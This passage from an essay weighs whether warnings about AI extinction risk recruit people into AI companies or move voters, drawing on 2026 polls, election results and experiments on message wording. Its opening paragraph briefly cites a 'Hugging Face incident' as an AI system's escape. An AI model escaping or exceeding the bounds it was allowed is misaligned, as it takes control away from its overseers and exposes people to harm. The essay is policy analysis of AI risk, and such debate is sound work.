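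This argument relies heavily on a very general impression of American government. One reply, from a forum discussion also headed *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, is that dangerous AI would probably do a lot of lesser damage before it could wipe out humanity. Slower development gives people more time to notice each accident and correct their mistakes. The Hugging Face incident looks like an accident of this kind. Institutions that are getting worse in general can still learn something from a particular machine's escape.

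Others accept most of what Landau-Taylor says about the past but think that profit has since made recruitment by warnings unimportant. They doubt that someone who hears a warning today and decides to build AI out of contrariness is likely to advance the frontier. Their view is plausible for ordinary hires but less convincing for the few senior researchers a company can't easily replace. High pay also doesn't explain why an already rich investor or founder would choose AI.

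### Do warnings move voters?

The largest benefit warnings could have in 2026 is political. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from late September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% chose slowing down.

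Other polls show opinion leaning the same way. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025. Support was 74% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters and found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, though few people would probably tell a pollster they opposed one.

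But very few people base their vote on the issue. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). After the November midterm elections, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

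This matters because politicians can ignore an opinion that loses them no votes. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public gives an issue low priority, lobbies and officials mostly decide the policy, and that in the United States this currently favours speeding AI up. They come from campaigning organisations, so they have a reason to call for more campaigning. Still, a political network backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and other technology investors started with about $100 million, and by early October Congress had passed no law to regulate AI. 蕃新聞's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) reported that President Trump had announced that several developers would follow safety principles voluntarily, but that the agreements specified no penalty for breaking them.

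Voters have had more effect locally. In November, opponents of new data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. This could slow AI companies down, since they need the computing power that data centres provide. People complained mostly about electricity bills, water and the environment, and some in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless". In the discussion Mills describes, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that broader anxieties about AI also influenced how people saw data centres, and that executives' warnings about jobs and other risks had reinforced those anxieties.

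The experiments with headlines and articles showed that warnings can make people more worried, and sometimes more favourable to regulation, but the polls can't separate the warnings' effect on public opinion from that of the events of 2026. Some polls suggest that the warnings had rather little effect. Quinnipiac found that the proportion of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and late September, even though Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown in between. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the proportion of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the proportion of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, although both groups had heard the warnings.

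Engagious also found that people in its focus groups supported six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. If that is true of voters in general, campaigners could get much of the regulation they want without mentioning extinction, and extinction warnings account for less of the public support.

### Can better wording reduce the recruitment effect?

If warnings do some good and some harm, campaigners might be able to keep the good and reduce the harm by wording them differently. Nobody has tested whether the wording affects who goes to work for an AI company. Some common suggestions for wording have indirect support, while others are guesses.

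One suggestion is to explain how the harm would reach the people who build AI, so that listeners can't think of it as somebody else's problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues along these lines that racing makes nuclear instability and failures of safety research more likely, that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage, and that cooperation is therefore in everyone's own interest. That may persuade a government adviser, but people can accept that a risk applies to them and take it anyway.

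In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice gave faster progress and a higher immediate payoff, but added to the player's own risk, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers conclude that attitudes to risk alone didn't explain the unsafe choices, and that players' early habits, their opponents' behaviour and their fear of falling behind also mattered.

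This better supports a different suggestion, which is to avoid describing AI as a race or a prize. If fear of falling behind makes people less careful, a warning that dwells on who is ahead could make listeners hurry. Engagious found some conservative men who worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, although most of these men supported a binding international agreement. But neither study compared a warning that mentioned the race with one that didn't, and choosing a move in a game with small payoffs is very different from choosing a career. A campaigner could perhaps mention the race along with a possible agreement to end it, but nobody knows whether this would put off recruits.

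Leaving technical recipes out of warnings is sensible and loses little, since voters don't need to know how to train a model. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it reason step by step. A small circle of enthusiasts knew the technique for a few years before it became public, and then companies began training models to do it. The post says that this delay "drastically" slowed progress, and a commenter reasonably asked how anyone knew. But leaving out the recipe doesn't remove the appeal of the problem. Ted Taylor refused to describe his simple atomic bomb, and a Princeton student designed one anyway.

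The best-supported suggestion is to offer people an effective alternative to joining an AI company. Frightening messages work better when they say that the recommended action works, and the warning about mirror life gave scientists an easy alternative. It is still an inference that a student who hears about government testing or safety research would choose that work over a job at Anthropic, and some safety jobs are at Anthropic.

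Finally, campaigners can choose whom to warn. Most voters couldn't get a job building frontier AI, so a warning aimed at retired voters should recruit almost nobody. The messages that do best with the general public, about jobs and children, may also be safer. A story about a chatbot that harmed a teenager makes AI look badly made, which is less likely to attract people to building it than the idea that humanity's fate is at stake. This is conjecture too, and even if it's right, a law that protects children from chatbots might not reduce the risk of extinction.

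The audience campaigners most want to reach is riskier to warn. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend targeting a group they call Tech-Positive Urbanites, about 20 million people across five countries who are highly educated, use AI avidly, worry acutely about its risks and often take part in protests. The traits that make them promising activists would also make some of them promising employees at AI companies. Campaigners also can't confine a public warning to its intended audience, as the spread of Coxon's post to 150 million views shows.

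This advice is harder to accept if it means making AI sound weaker than the speaker believes it is. Somebody who thinks AI could kill everyone can't explain why without saying it may become extremely powerful, and listeners deserve to know what may happen to them. If listeners later find out that campaigners toned down the danger for tactical reasons, they will have less reason to believe the next warning. Only 24% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had even some trust in the leaders of AI companies, so campaigners would lose an advantage over them if they became known for the same evasiveness.

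Marcus has nearly the opposite complaint about honesty, which is that many warnings exaggerate how soon AGI will arrive. He thinks preparing for the future has to start with a realistic view of the present. If he is right, more accurate warnings would also be less exciting. But if Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, an accurate warning has to include that fact, which is the one most likely to interest an ambitious engineer, though it can leave out what the engineer would be paid.
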